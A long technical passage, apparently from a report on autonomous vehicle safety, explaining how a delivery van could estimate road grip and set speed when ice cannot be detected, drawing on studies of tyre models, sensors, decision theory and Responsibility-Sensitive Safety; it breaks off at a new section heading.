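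The planner has to choose a path that the van can follow at the lowest possible grip, μ − Δμ, which is the estimated grip minus its error. Suppose the van's sensors can establish only that the road is wet, and that grip on a road that looks wet could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The input should then be 0.45 with an error of 0.35. The lowest possible grip is 0.1, which is below the minimum in the van's operational design domain (ODD), so the van cannot confirm that it is within its ODD on any road that looks wet. If an engineer reduced the stated error to 0.1 to keep the van running, the planner would assume that grip was at least 0.35. The written ODD would not change, but the van could now drive onto an icy bridge too fast.

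Changes in grip along the road make this harder. In Conrad and Schildbach's design, a single friction value and its error apply everywhere the car could drive in the next 6 seconds. At 50 km/h the van travels 83 m in that time, so one value may have to describe both a wet approach road and a frozen bridge. Every limit in the ODD therefore needs an input that can measure it far enough ahead. An automatic ODD check during operation would need the same input.

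### A table for the bridge

The van in this example has cameras, an air thermometer, wheel-speed sensors, a stored map and a data link to its depot. The table traces five conditions to those inputs.

| Condition | Input | What it shows | What it leaves open | Who else knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | Cameras, air thermometer, wheel speeds | A shiny surface, air temperature, and any wheel slip where the van is now | Whether the bridge ahead is icy | A road authority with a sensor in the bridge surface, or a vehicle that has just crossed |
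| Water depth | Cameras | The edges and surface of the water | How deep it is, and whether the road beneath is intact | A roadside depth gauge or a maintenance crew |
| Closed lane | Cameras, map | Visible cones and signs, and the usual lane layout | A closure beyond the cameras' view or newer than the map | The road authority, the work crew or the police |
| Officer's earlier signal | Cameras, stored record of the signal | The gesture while the officer is visible, and the time it was given | Whether the order still applies once the officer is hidden | The officer, or remote staff in contact with the police |
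| Worn tyres | Wheel speeds | A slightly faster rotation, because a worn tyre is smaller | Tread depth, since low pressure has a similar effect | The mechanic who last inspected the van |

The last column can help the team find a cheaper fix than a new sensor. The van may have no sensor that can measure tread depth, but the depot can send the mechanic's measurement to the planner. Worn tyres are therefore a context gap as well as a sensing gap for this van, and a data link may be enough. If nobody else knows the grip on a particular bridge, the team needs a better sensor or a safe way to drive without knowing it.

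The team should also apply the questions about range and delay to what other people know. A tread measurement from last week is still useful because tyres wear slowly. A report that the bridge was clear an hour ago may be worthless if the temperature has since dropped below freezing.

A table with one condition per row can hide dangerous combinations. A van may be safe with worn tyres on a dry road or with new tyres in shallow water, but it can hydroplane with worn tyres in the same water. Conrad and Schildbach planned to test extreme values in pairs because testing every combination would have required too many simulations. Five conditions make only ten pairs, which a team can discuss in an afternoon.

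### When analysts share the designers' assumptions

When the van's designers analyse it, they are likely to overlook any conditions they missed while designing it. Adler and Klaes give the example of a mobile robot in an open work yard. If its engineers do not know that a type of moving object is present there, the robot's evasive manoeuvres may not suit that object. Guide words do not remove this problem. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* concludes that a study's success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together.

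A table in which every condition has a good sensor is one sign of shared assumptions, because the team may have listed only what the sensors can detect. Another sign is an incident or near miss involving a condition missing from the table.

Independent analysis helps reveal these omissions. For CV-HAZOP, at least three of the four contributors analysed each location, then compared their results. When separate lists overlap little, each analyst has probably missed many conditions, and the amount of overlap can also help estimate how many conditions nobody has found. But all four contributors worked at the same Austrian institute, so they may have shared some blind spots. The van's developers would do better to include a delivery driver and someone who maintains bridges.

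Software can also search for scenarios that people have not considered. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes a system that generates layouts in a simulator and flags those in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The layouts can include clutter, narrow passages and objects that block the view. Such a search could find an awkward arrangement of obstacles that no analyst had imagined, but it would not find a slippery floor unless someone had made slipperiness a variable in the simulator.

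### When the list falls out of date

Even a complete list would become incomplete as the van, its routes and the rules change. CV-HAZOP has grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. Conrad and Schildbach's planner is for German motorways, and they list unfamiliar signs in other European countries as a possible triggering condition.

Changes to the vehicle can make an existing row wrong. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on or study automotive perception. The interviewees said new sensors change the resolution, range or field of view that earlier requirements depended on. If engineers then postpone recalibration, the software that combines the sensors' data may receive inconsistent inputs.

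A team can spot outdated rows by recording the date, hardware and software version for each one. If the row on closed lanes gives a range for a camera that the company replaced in spring, the figure is out of date even if nobody has reported a problem. A new delivery route is also a reason to review the list, because the route may include the van's first tunnel or level crossing.

### When requirements lose their evidence

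Even a current list can lose its connection to the tests that support it. Saeeda and Abraham use the term *requirements debt* for accumulated requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated. One cause, which they call semantic drift, is that the written requirement no longer matches what the trained model does. Another is a test backlog that grows when developers update the software faster than they can check it.

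Suppose the van is required to identify cones 60 m away, and its software passes a test of this in January. In March the team retrains the model to recognise cyclists better. The requirement and the January test result are still on file, but neither shows how far away the retrained model can identify cones.

A team can find such a break by picking a condition and trying to trace it to a requirement, a test and a result for the software now on the road. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a table that makes this easier. Each row links a concern about the AI to a requirement that the team can judge as met or unmet, and to the measurements that provide the evidence. They illustrate the method with a driverless regional train.

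They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole system's safety may be unclear. A van that identifies 99% of cones could still be dangerous if most of the cones it misses are on unlit roads at night.

Saeeda and Abraham recommend a *debt register*, a list of overdue tests and other unfinished checks. This seems sensible, but their interviews do not show how often requirements debt leads to accidents or whether a register prevents them. For the van, the register would record in March that nobody had retested the 60 m range for cones. The team should treat that range as unknown until someone retests it.

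## Estimating what sensors can reveal about road grip

The van's team can retest how well the software detects cones by setting some out and measuring how far away it identifies them. Grip is harder to check because nobody can see it, and none of the van's inputs measures it on the road ahead. Before deciding how fast the van may drive, the team needs to know how much each kind of sensor can reveal about grip.

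Emergency braking systems in today's cars assume a dry road to avoid false alarms, according to Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*. They do not try to measure grip. Suppose such a system assumes μ = 0.7 and starts braking at 50 km/h, 14 m from a stopped lorry. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car would still be doing 46 km/h when it hit the lorry.

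### Why light braking reveals so little

When a car brakes, its wheels turn slightly more slowly than if they rolled freely. *Slip* is the relative difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the vehicle. At 50 km/h, 1% slip means the tyre's surface moves at 49.5 km/h. A car can calculate slip from its wheel-speed sensors and a separate estimate of its own speed, so many attempts to estimate grip start with slip.

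The brush model is a simple account of how slip produces force. As *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) describes, it divides the contact area between tyre and road into infinitesimal pieces that behave like the bristles of a brush. Each bristle sticks to the road at the front of the contact area and bends as it moves back. If it bends far enough, its pull exceeds what friction can hold, and it slides. Under light braking nearly all the bristles stick, so the force depends mostly on their stiffness, and grip affects only the few that slide at the back.

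In the model, the braking force F divided by the load N is:

F/N = μ[1 − (1 − θ)³], with θ = Cs/(3μ)

Here s is the slip and C is the tyre's stiffness, or how steeply F/N rises with slip at first. The formula applies until θ reaches 1, when every bristle slides and F/N equals μ. Multiplying out the brackets shows where grip enters:

F/N = Cs − C²s²/(3μ) + C³s³/(27μ²)

The first term does not contain μ, and the other two are very small when the slip is small. On a level road with negligible air resistance, F/N is also the car's deceleration in units of g. The table uses C = 20, a plausible value for a car tyre.

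| Braking | Slip at μ = 0.9 | Slip at μ = 0.3 | Difference in tyre speed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 0.255% | 0.265% | 1.5 mm/s |
| 0.25 g | 1.39% | 2.02% | 88 mm/s |

At 0.05 g, the two roads are nearly indistinguishable. A tyre that is 4% less stiff would produce the same difference in slip on a single road. Hariharan and colleagues note that temperature, wear and inflation pressure can obscure the link between stiffness and grip. Losing 1 mm of tread also makes a tyre with a 320 mm radius turn 0.3% faster, which is more than the entire slip under light braking.

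Braking at 0.25 g would let a car tell the two roads apart, but the car would lose almost 9 km/h every second. On ice with μ = 0.1 it could not brake that hard, because the tyres would reach their limit at 0.1 g. Light braking at 0.05 g would use half the available grip on that ice, but the slip would be only 0.31%.

### Learning from ordinary driving

One long-standing approach infers grip from how steeply force rises with slip. In the brush model, the initial slope is just C, which has no fixed relation to μ. Real surfaces do affect the slope, but *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* reports that slope estimates are noisy and that the slope may not follow grip from one surface to another.

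Another approach is to fit a complete tyre curve to the available data and read off its peak. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) tested this in simulation. A curve fitted to data up to 2% slip rose far above the true peak, so a car using it would have greatly overestimated its grip. The estimate became accurate with data up to 8% slip, which included the peak.

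Hariharan and colleagues, two of whom work for the tyre maker Goodyear, used machine learning to look for subtler patterns in ordinary driving. They recorded about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, using one type of electric car on winter tyres. An optical sensor supplied the correct label for each stretch of road. One model used four quantities calculated over 4 seconds of driving, including how quickly the slip changed. The other, a neural network, used 13 signals over 2 seconds, such as wheel speeds and accelerations.

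The first model identified 92% of the snow and ice samples and the second 89%. Each mistook no more than 2% of the dry or damp samples for snow or ice. These results are surprisingly good for a car that is only cruising, but they may not hold on new roads. A new 4-second sample began every 0.1 seconds, so neighbouring samples shared 97.5% of their data, and one could be used for training and the other for testing. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also ran the models on separate drives, where both generally recognised snow, but did not calculate error rates for them.

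False warnings would also make up a larger share of all warnings where ice is rare. If 1% of a car's driving is on snow or ice, a model that detects 92% of it and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest would produce about two false warnings for every correct one.

The study left out wet roads, partly because tyres behave similarly on wet and dry surfaces when slip is small. The models might therefore be able to tell a wet bridge from an icy one, but the study did not test this. Even if they could, the warning would come too late for the van. Hariharan and colleagues expect a delay of about 3 seconds, because the software smooths its results over time. The delay begins only when the van's wheels reach the ice, and at 50 km/h the van travels 42 m in 3 seconds.

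### Braking hard on purpose

Braking or accelerating hard enough to bring a car's tyres near their limit can reveal more about grip than everyday driving does. Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Roadway Friction Screening and Measurement with Automated Vehicle Telematics and Control* that slip in everyday driving mostly stays below 5%, too little to show peak grip. They propose that automated vehicles brake or accelerate this hard while travelling empty.

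Their controller repeatedly speeds the car up and slows it down, choosing accelerations that should keep the error in the grip estimate small. It must leave enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, without forcing the vehicle behind to brake too sharply. The software then estimates peak grip by fitting a standard tyre curve to the measured slip and force.

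In simulation, the car began at 36 km/h, 10 m behind a vehicle that braked as hard as it could. The car reached high slip without a collision. Li and colleagues then tested an automated car following an imaginary vehicle on a dry concrete road in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. Repeated runs gave similar estimates at the same places.

This shows that the method is repeatable on one dry road. Li and colleagues give no independent measurement of that road's grip, so every run could have had the same error. The root-mean-square error of 0.0303 they report measures how closely a smooth curve fitted the relationship between the car's acceleration and the squared error of its estimates, not the error in grip.

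The method assumes that peak force occurs at the same slip on every surface, but in the brush model that slip is 3μ/C, which is 13.5% at μ = 0.9 and 4.5% at μ = 0.3. A value calibrated on dry concrete might therefore be wrong on ice. The test could also start a skid on ice, and a following driver might be unable to stop.

Li and colleagues also simulated combining measurements from two such test vehicles with those from ordinary cars in Champaign County, Illinois. They weighted each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so one precise measurement could outweigh many poor ones. For example, if a test vehicle's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, adding independent estimates from nine ordinary cars, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, reduces the combined standard deviation only to 0.045.

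The simulation treated grip as uniform along each road segment, typically about a mile (1.6 km) long. That may be detailed enough to help a road agency decide where to resurface, but it would not protect the van, because a single grip value for a mile of road could miss a short icy bridge.

*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* describes a way to estimate road grip from hard braking and cornering in a recorded drive. The software keeps only the moments of high slip, calculates the grip at each one, and fits a smooth curve along the route. In simulation, this was more accurate than common methods that estimate grip during the drive.

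Where the car never reached high slip, the fitted curve returns towards the average for the whole drive and its uncertainty grows. A car that crossed an icy bridge gently could therefore add a near-average grip value to the map. Unless the next car also receives the uncertainty, it might treat the bridge as ordinary road.

### Looking at the road ahead

All these methods measure grip only where a vehicle has already been, and a measurement under the van's own wheels is of limited use even a short distance ahead. Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues, in *Friction-Aware Speed Planning with Gaussian Process Uncertainty and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, a manuscript submitted in 2026 from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, model how grip varies along a road. In their model, the correlation between departures from the expected grip at two points d metres apart is:

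(1 + a)e^(−a), with a = √3 × d/15

The 15 m scale is based on braking data from a test track. At 50 km/h the van must detect ice at least 31 m before the bridge, and at that distance the correlation in grip is only 0.13. Grip may change more gradually on many public roads, but the bridge is dangerous because grip changes abruptly there.

Cameras and lidar can examine the road before the van reaches it. The strength of lidar's reflected light can help identify the surface, but Karyotakis and colleagues note that car-grade sensors return few points beyond 50 m. Cameras have a longer range, though fewer pixels cover each metre of distant road. AHEAD, a product from the Swedish company Klimator, combines a laser sensor with a camera and can detect the road's condition 25 m ahead, according to World Highways' *Klimator monitor Swedish road conditions*.

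Whether 25 m is enough depends on speed. Suppose the van takes one second to react, the approach road has μ = 0.5, and the van must slow to 19 km/h before the ice. A 25 m warning would then be enough at speeds up to about 44 km/h, and a 50 m warning at speeds up to about 66 km/h. At 50 km/h, the AHEAD system's range would be too short even if it identified every patch of ice correctly.

A camera must also distinguish surfaces that look alike. In *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods*, Subramanian and Büker (2024) identify several obstacles in the research, including unbalanced datasets and a shortage of techniques for applying models to new conditions. Either could cause a system to fail to recognize thin ice.

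Some camera systems estimate grip directly. Ojala and Seppänen's model predicts a friction factor from one image and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. High uncertainty could warn the planner that the image is ambiguous. But the model gives only one factor for the whole visible road, and Ojala and Seppänen recommend extending the analysis to individual pixels.

Other systems first identify the type of surface. *Vehicle Road Grip Estimation using a Front-facing Camera and Temperature Readings* (Gelotte, 2023) uses a camera to classify dry and wet asphalt, gravel, and roads covered in snow or ice. A planner must then convert the label into a range of possible grip. Karyotakis and colleagues use a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for ice in one simulation. Even if the camera correctly identifies ice, the distance needed to stop from 50 km/h could then be from 33 m to 98 m.

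For damp asphalt, they use a grip range of 0.6 to 1.0. They treat this as the 95% interval of a normal distribution centred on 0.8, and increase the uncertainty with distance because the camera becomes less reliable. If a designer accepts a 10% chance that the true grip is lower than assumed, the planner should use 0.67.

Karyotakis and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs on damp asphalt, in which the car had 30 m to slow to 5 km/h. The car failed in 6.2% of runs when the accepted risk was set at 10%, and in 0.7% when it was set at 1%. In another test, the car followed a vehicle from snow onto ice. Failures stayed close to the 10% target only when the controller assumed that the vehicle in front had high grip and could stop quickly.

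These results show a planner can turn a well-measured uncertainty into a predictable risk. But the simulations drew the true grip from the same ranges the controller assumed, so they do not show whether those ranges fit real roads. They also assumed the camera had identified the surface correctly. If the camera labelled thin ice as damp asphalt, the planner would calculate a stopping distance of 15 m from 50 km/h, but the car might need 98 m.

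### Cold roads and false warnings

Temperature can help when the road's appearance is ambiguous. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* (Almkvist, David and colleagues, 2023) compared a car's air thermometer with a road-weather model that calculates road surface temperature. The comparison used measurements from vehicles and roadside weather stations. The true positive rate was 67% with the thermometer and 94% with the model. A measure of overall accuracy, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

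These figures concern surface temperature, and a road below 0°C is not necessarily slippery. Roads this cold were often wet or moist when the vehicles measured them, because winter maintenance had prevented ice.

Almkvist and colleagues calculate that a dashboard camera combined with an air thermometer should detect 93% of slippery occasions, with a false-warning rate as high as 73%. They do not specify in the abstract whether the 73% is the share of warnings that are false or the share of safe occasions on which the system gives a warning.

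Suppose a car encounters 1,000 cold stretches of road, of which 100 are slippery, and it warns on 93 of those. If 73% of all its warnings are false, it also gives about 250 false warnings, affecting 28% of the safe stretches. If it instead warns on 73% of the safe stretches, it gives 657 false warnings, and only about one warning in eight is correct. Until someone establishes which meaning applies, a designer can't use the 73% to predict how often a car will slow down unnecessarily. In this example, though, most warnings would be false either way, and the car would give no warning on seven slippery stretches.

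The people who maintain the roads already have some of the missing information. Almkvist (2022), in *A glimpse of the future for winter maintenance*, describes combining weather stations, forecasts, vehicle data and maintenance data to plan routes for salting lorries. The resulting salting records could also help a car distinguish a treated wet road from an icy one, but they would need to include the time of treatment, because rain and traffic can remove salt. If those records exist but never reach the car, it has a context gap.

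Almkvist's slides carry the name of Klimator, which sells road-weather software. The company may benefit from favourable results, so independent tests would be useful.

### Combining partial evidence

The available methods have different strengths, especially in how far ahead they can provide information.

| Method | What it measures | How far ahead | What is known about its error |
|---|---|---|---|
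| Wheel signals in ordinary driving | Small changes in slip and vehicle motion | Nothing ahead of the wheels | Detected 89% to 92% of snow and ice samples, possibly with overlap between training and test data |
| Deliberate hard braking | Force near the tyre's limit | Nothing ahead of the wheels | Repeated runs agreed on dry concrete, with no independent check |
| Camera | Appearance of the surface | Further than lidar, with less detail at a distance | May confuse wet and icy roads |
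| Lidar | Strength of reflected laser light | About 50 m before data become sparse | Performance falls with distance |
| Road-weather model | Calculated surface temperature | Wherever the model covers the road | 94% true positive rate for temperature, not grip |
| Warnings from other cars | Conditions where those cars have driven | Anywhere the fleet has recently been | Depends on the cars' sensors and tyres, and on the warning's age |

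Combining methods can help if they fail for different reasons. Karyotakis and colleagues cite earlier work in which surface classification and local slip measurement were each insufficient alone but performed substantially better together in critical situations. Hariharan and colleagues suggest combining images, weather data and vehicle signals, and placing more confidence in the result when they agree.

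Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they share a cause of error. If each method misses 10% of icy bridges and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if both methods miss thin, transparent ice, they could miss the same 10%. So adding a weather model to the van's camera would probably help more than adding a second camera.

Adding a data source may also improve estimates only slightly. *Neural Network-based road friction estimation using road weather information*, a master's thesis from Chalmers, compared two neural networks that sorted roads into six friction classes, one using only a car's own sensors and the other also using weather data. The weather data raised accuracy from 45.27% to 49.03%. Both networks were wrong more than half the time, though some mistakes may have been between neighbouring classes, which would matter less than mistaking ice for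 dry asphalt.

Warnings from other cars could fill some of the gaps. One carmaker's vehicles produced 2.4 million slippery-road warnings in Finland in January 2024, according to Fintraffic's *Exchange of operationally valuable and safety-critical data within ecosystems* (2024). That suggests wide coverage in winter, but the total does not show how many warnings were correct. False warnings are a recognised problem in such systems. Axenhamn and Greppe tried to reduce them with machine learning in *Autoencoder and Active Learning to Reduce False Positive Warnings* (2023).

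Even when one car's warning is correct, its grip estimate may be wrong for another vehicle. Vinnova's *Tyre road friction correlation to enable autonomous driving* describes a project that tested tyres on ice and snow with a dedicated friction meter and produced separate mappings for three winter tyres. A van on worn tyres may have less grip than the car that reported the bridge. Li and colleagues try to correct for such differences by estimating a separate bias for each vehicle, which works only if several vehicles measure the same roads.

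### Waymo's account and human judgement

Waymo has described how its robotaxis combine some of these sources, but it has not published enough to show how accurately they judge grip. Waymo claims in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its AI can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surfaces. When the system detects lower traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. The cars also draw on the behaviour of other road users and share data with other Waymo cars in the same city.

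Waymo says each of its cars navigates by what it sees "(and feels)", which suggests that it uses the car's response to the road as well as cameras, radar and lidar. But Waymo does not give error rates or say how far ahead its cars can identify ice. It also does not report separate results for white ice and black ice, although a street covered in white ice is much easier to recognise. Data shared between cars cannot help the first Waymo car that reaches an icy bridge.

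Waymo reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy conditions and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall, so snow is a small part of its experience. The company also tests in simulation and on closed courses, where it can safely make a car lose traction on ice. These tests could provide the missing error rates if Waymo measured the actual grip and published it alongside the cars' estimates.

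Human drivers face many of the same limits. A driver who slows at 0.05 g feels the same deceleration on dry asphalt as on ice, and black ice can look like water to a person. A driver may do better by using context that the car lacks, such as remembering that a bridge freezes before the rest of the road.

Subramanian and Büker argue that automated vehicles do not yet fully match human judgement and experience, and they cite accidents on slippery roads. Accident totals are poor evidence of how well people judge grip, because a driver may recognise that a road is icy and still go too fast, which is a response failure, or may misjudge the ice and cross it safely by luck.

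To compare drivers with the car directly, researchers could ask drivers to estimate a road's grip before braking on it, record the car's estimate at the same point, and then measure the grip with a friction meter. The test should include wet roads, salted roads and thin ice, because testing only on dry asphalt and deep snow would make both the drivers and the car look more accurate than they are.

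## Choosing a response when a condition cannot be known

Even if the van uses every method of estimating grip, it will sometimes have to set its speed when it cannot detect whether the road is wet or icy.

Suppose a van's sensors give the same reading on an icy road as on a road with grip. Driving at normal speed has a loss of 0 if the road has grip and 1,000 if it is icy, because the van crashes. Driving at reduced speed has a loss of 1 on either road, because the van arrives late. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio between the losses matters.

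If the probability of ice is p, the expected loss is 1,000p at normal speed and 1 at reduced speed. The two are equal when p = 0.001. On a mild day with an ice probability of 0.0005, the expected loss at normal speed is 0.5, so normal speed is the better choice. On a colder day with a probability of 0.005, it is 5, and the van should slow down. The road looks the same on both days, so the van needs some other input, such as the temperature, to tell them apart.

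The van should slow down when the probability of ice on a crossing is higher than the cost of slowing down divided by the cost of a crash. If the team set those costs at 1 and 10,000, the threshold would be 0.0001. The probability of ice is also difficult to estimate. At 0.001, ten times the threshold, the van would still have a 37% chance of meeting no ice in 1,000 crossings, so a long run of safe crossings is weak evidence that normal speed is the right choice.

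A perfect ice sensor would let the van slow down only on ice, at an average cost of p. Without it, the van pays 1,000p or 1, whichever is smaller. The value of the sensor for each crossing is the difference:

value = min(1,000p, 1) − p

This is 0.4995 at p = 0.0005 and 0.995 at p = 0.005, with a maximum of 0.999 at the threshold. It never reaches 1, because the van can always slow down instead. An expensive sensor therefore makes sense for a van that would otherwise have to drive slowly on wet roads every day, but not for one that encounters such a road once a month.

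An imperfect sensor has no value if its readings never change the van's speed. Suppose the probability of ice is p = 0.005, and a sensor detects 80% of icy roads and gives a false alarm on 2% of the others. When it gives no warning, the probability of ice is still 0.00102, just above the threshold for slowing down, so the van should slow down with or without a warning. If the sensor detected 90% of icy roads, the probability after no warning would be about 0.0005, and the van could keep to its normal speed. Its average cost would then fall from 1 to 0.52.

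### The most any controller can achieve

The two-state example is simple enough to solve by hand. For more complicated tasks, *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper limit on the average performance of any controller that uses a given sensor. The limit holds whether the controller is a short list of rules or a neural network with billions of parameters.

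The limit depends on two quantities. R₀ is the best average score a robot can get while ignoring its sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. I is the mutual information between the sensor's readings and the true state of the world, or how much a reading reduces uncertainty about that state on average. For a single decision, one version of the limit is the largest score R that satisfies:

R ln(R/R₀) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − R₀)) ≤ I

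The left side is zero when R equals R₀ and grows as R rises above it, so a sensor with I = 0 cannot improve on R₀. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where only one of the two paths is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. Guessing gives R₀ = 0.5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time has I = 0.193, which gives a limit of 0.8. The robot reaches this limit by following the sensor, so better software could not improve on it.

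In one test, Majumdar and colleagues had a robot choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that no controller using a sensor that measured distance along 5 rays could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor avoided a collision about 86% of the time. A designer with the 5-ray sensor would have to replace it to match that result.

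Some tasks need very little sensing. In another test, a robot had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left once and then right twice took it to the goal from every possible starting position. With a sensor that gave random readings, this plan, which used no sensor readings, scored 3.425 out of 5, close to the calculated limit of 3.5. Stopping before floodwater is similar because it works whatever the depth.

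The limit can be too high when danger is rare. In the two-state example, suppose a crash scores 0, an undelayed trip scores 1, and always slowing down scores 0.999. At p = 0.005, the sensor that detects 80% of icy roads has I of about 0.013. The formula then allows a perfect score, although relying on the sensor is no better than always slowing down. A low limit can therefore prove that a sensor is inadequate, but the formula cannot prove that one is adequate.

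The calculation also needs an accurate model of how often the sensor gives each reading in each state, and it works only for a finite set of actions. The van's team could list a few speeds, but it would struggle to estimate how often thin ice looks like water in a camera image.

### Five ways to respond

If the existing inputs are not good enough, the team has five main options.

| Response | Cost | Typical failure |
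|---|---|---|
| Add a sensor | Purchase, calibration and upkeep on every vehicle | The new sensor fails in the same conditions as the old ones |
| Obtain outside information | A data link, and a supplier who keeps the data current | The message is late, wrong or missing |
| Act so as to learn | Time, wear and some risk during the test | The result does not apply to the road ahead |
| Assume the worst | Lost speed on every safe road that looks dangerous | The real worst case is worse than the assumed one |
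| Restrict operation | Lost service | The restriction starts after the danger does |

Outside information can change the right speed for a van without any new sensor. Suppose the probability of ice on a bridge is 0.005 on a freezing night, and a record of fresh salt there reduces it to 0.0005. The van can then cross at normal speed. But if the salting lorry treated a different bridge, relying on the record makes a crash more likely.

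*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) recommends using messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment to adjust the probability of a hazard, without treating them as facts. It also points out that a local weather service becomes safety-critical as soon as a car relies on it to judge the road. A missing message is particularly dangerous because a van's software might treat the lack of a message from the road authority as a report that a bridge is clear.

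A system can act to gain information. Koopman and colleagues suggest braking gently now and then to check that the brakes still work. A system can also slow down to get a longer look at an object. A test is worthwhile only if the loss it causes is smaller than the value of the information. In the two-state example, that value is always less than 1, so a brake test that delays the van as much as slowing down for the bridge would be pointless, and it would measure conditions on the approach road rather than on the bridge.

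Restricting operation is sometimes the only safe choice. Koopman and colleagues describe a car that starts down a steep hill on dry pavement, hits ice halfway, and slides to the bottom, unable to stop. Slowing down after reaching the ice would not help. But a company has to know when to restrict its vehicles. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the November pause came after several cars had already caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

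### Assuming the worst

Assuming the worst requires no new equipment, but it can make a vehicle very slow. Suppose the van can see 50 m of clear road and takes 0.5 s to start braking. It must be able to stop within that distance:

0.5v + v²/(2μg) = 50

The first term is the distance covered before braking, and the second is the stopping distance given earlier. Solving for v gives about 83 km/h at μ = 0.7 and 34 km/h at μ = 0.1. At the lower speed, each kilometre takes about a minute longer. But if the van drives at 83 km/h and the road turns out to be icy, it will still be travelling at about 77 km/h after 50 m.

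A similar choice arises when one vehicle follows another. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for driving safely. Each rule pairs a condition that a car can check immediately, such as a safe distance, with a response that keeps the car safe if the response starts while the condition holds. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), no such rule can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

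For following another vehicle, the RSS minimum gap is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The following car's acceleration during its response time, ρ, is at most a, and it then brakes at b₁ or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than b₂. The first three terms add up to the longest distance the following car may need to stop, and the last is the shortest distance in which the car in front could stop. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

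The formula is only as good as its values for b₁ and b₂. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for many ranges of braking, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. These are four of their results:

| Braking by the following car | Braking by the car in front | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | Up to 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
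| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | More than 1 g | 727.2 m |

A designer who assumes that the car can always brake at 0.6 g, and that the car in front never brakes harder than 1 g, gets a gap of 40.5 m. If the following car is on ice and can brake at only 0.1 g while the car in front has good grip, it needs 338 m. The proof behind the rule would still be valid, but its assumption that the following car can brake at 0.6 g would be false. If the designer uses the most cautious values everywhere, the car will leave more than 700 m on a dry motorway in summer, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap.

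Koopman and colleagues also object to choosing a moderate limit and calling it the worst case, which they say "simply buries the problem". Braking harder than 1 g is unusual but possible, for example with better tyres. A car's own braking can be weaker than expected because of worn brakes, a downhill slope or a bend, where the tyres use some of their grip to turn.

They also found a flaw in the original formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before they stop. If the following car has much better brakes, it might hit the car in front while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. In the first row of the table, the original formula gives a gap of zero, and the corrected one gives 1.4 m.

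### Dividing the operational design domain

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many smaller parts, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorways, and another steep, icy roads. Each has its own limits on braking and other conditions, so engineers can prove that a following distance is safe within those limits. The car switches between them as conditions change. It would need the 727 m gap only on ice, and could use a much shorter one on dry pavement.

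This does not remove the uncertainty, because the car can still choose the wrong micro-ODD. Koopman and colleagues accept this, but argue that separating the proof from the choice makes the uncertainty easier to handle. The car can base its choice on what usually happens as well as on what its sensors show. For example, if the weather is near freezing as the car approaches a bridge, the car should switch to a micro-ODD that allows for ice, even if it has no information about the bridge's surface. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of these switches for future work.

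The method also lets a company start cautiously. A car could drive below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then go faster as engineers test particular combinations of road and weather. The service would be slow at first, and some roads may never be worth the engineering effort.

Like any limit in the ODD, these divisions depend on what the car can measure, so Koopman and colleagues recommend separate parts only where the car can observe or estimate the difference well enough. If the van cannot tell a wet bridge from an icy one, both must belong to the same part, and the van has to cross either one at the speed set for ice.

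The research had funding from Intel, where one of its authors, Weast, worked. Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet at the time, so Intel had an interest in presenting it as workable. The paper's criticisms are therefore more persuasive than its proposed remedy, which it supports with calculations and examples but no road tests.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

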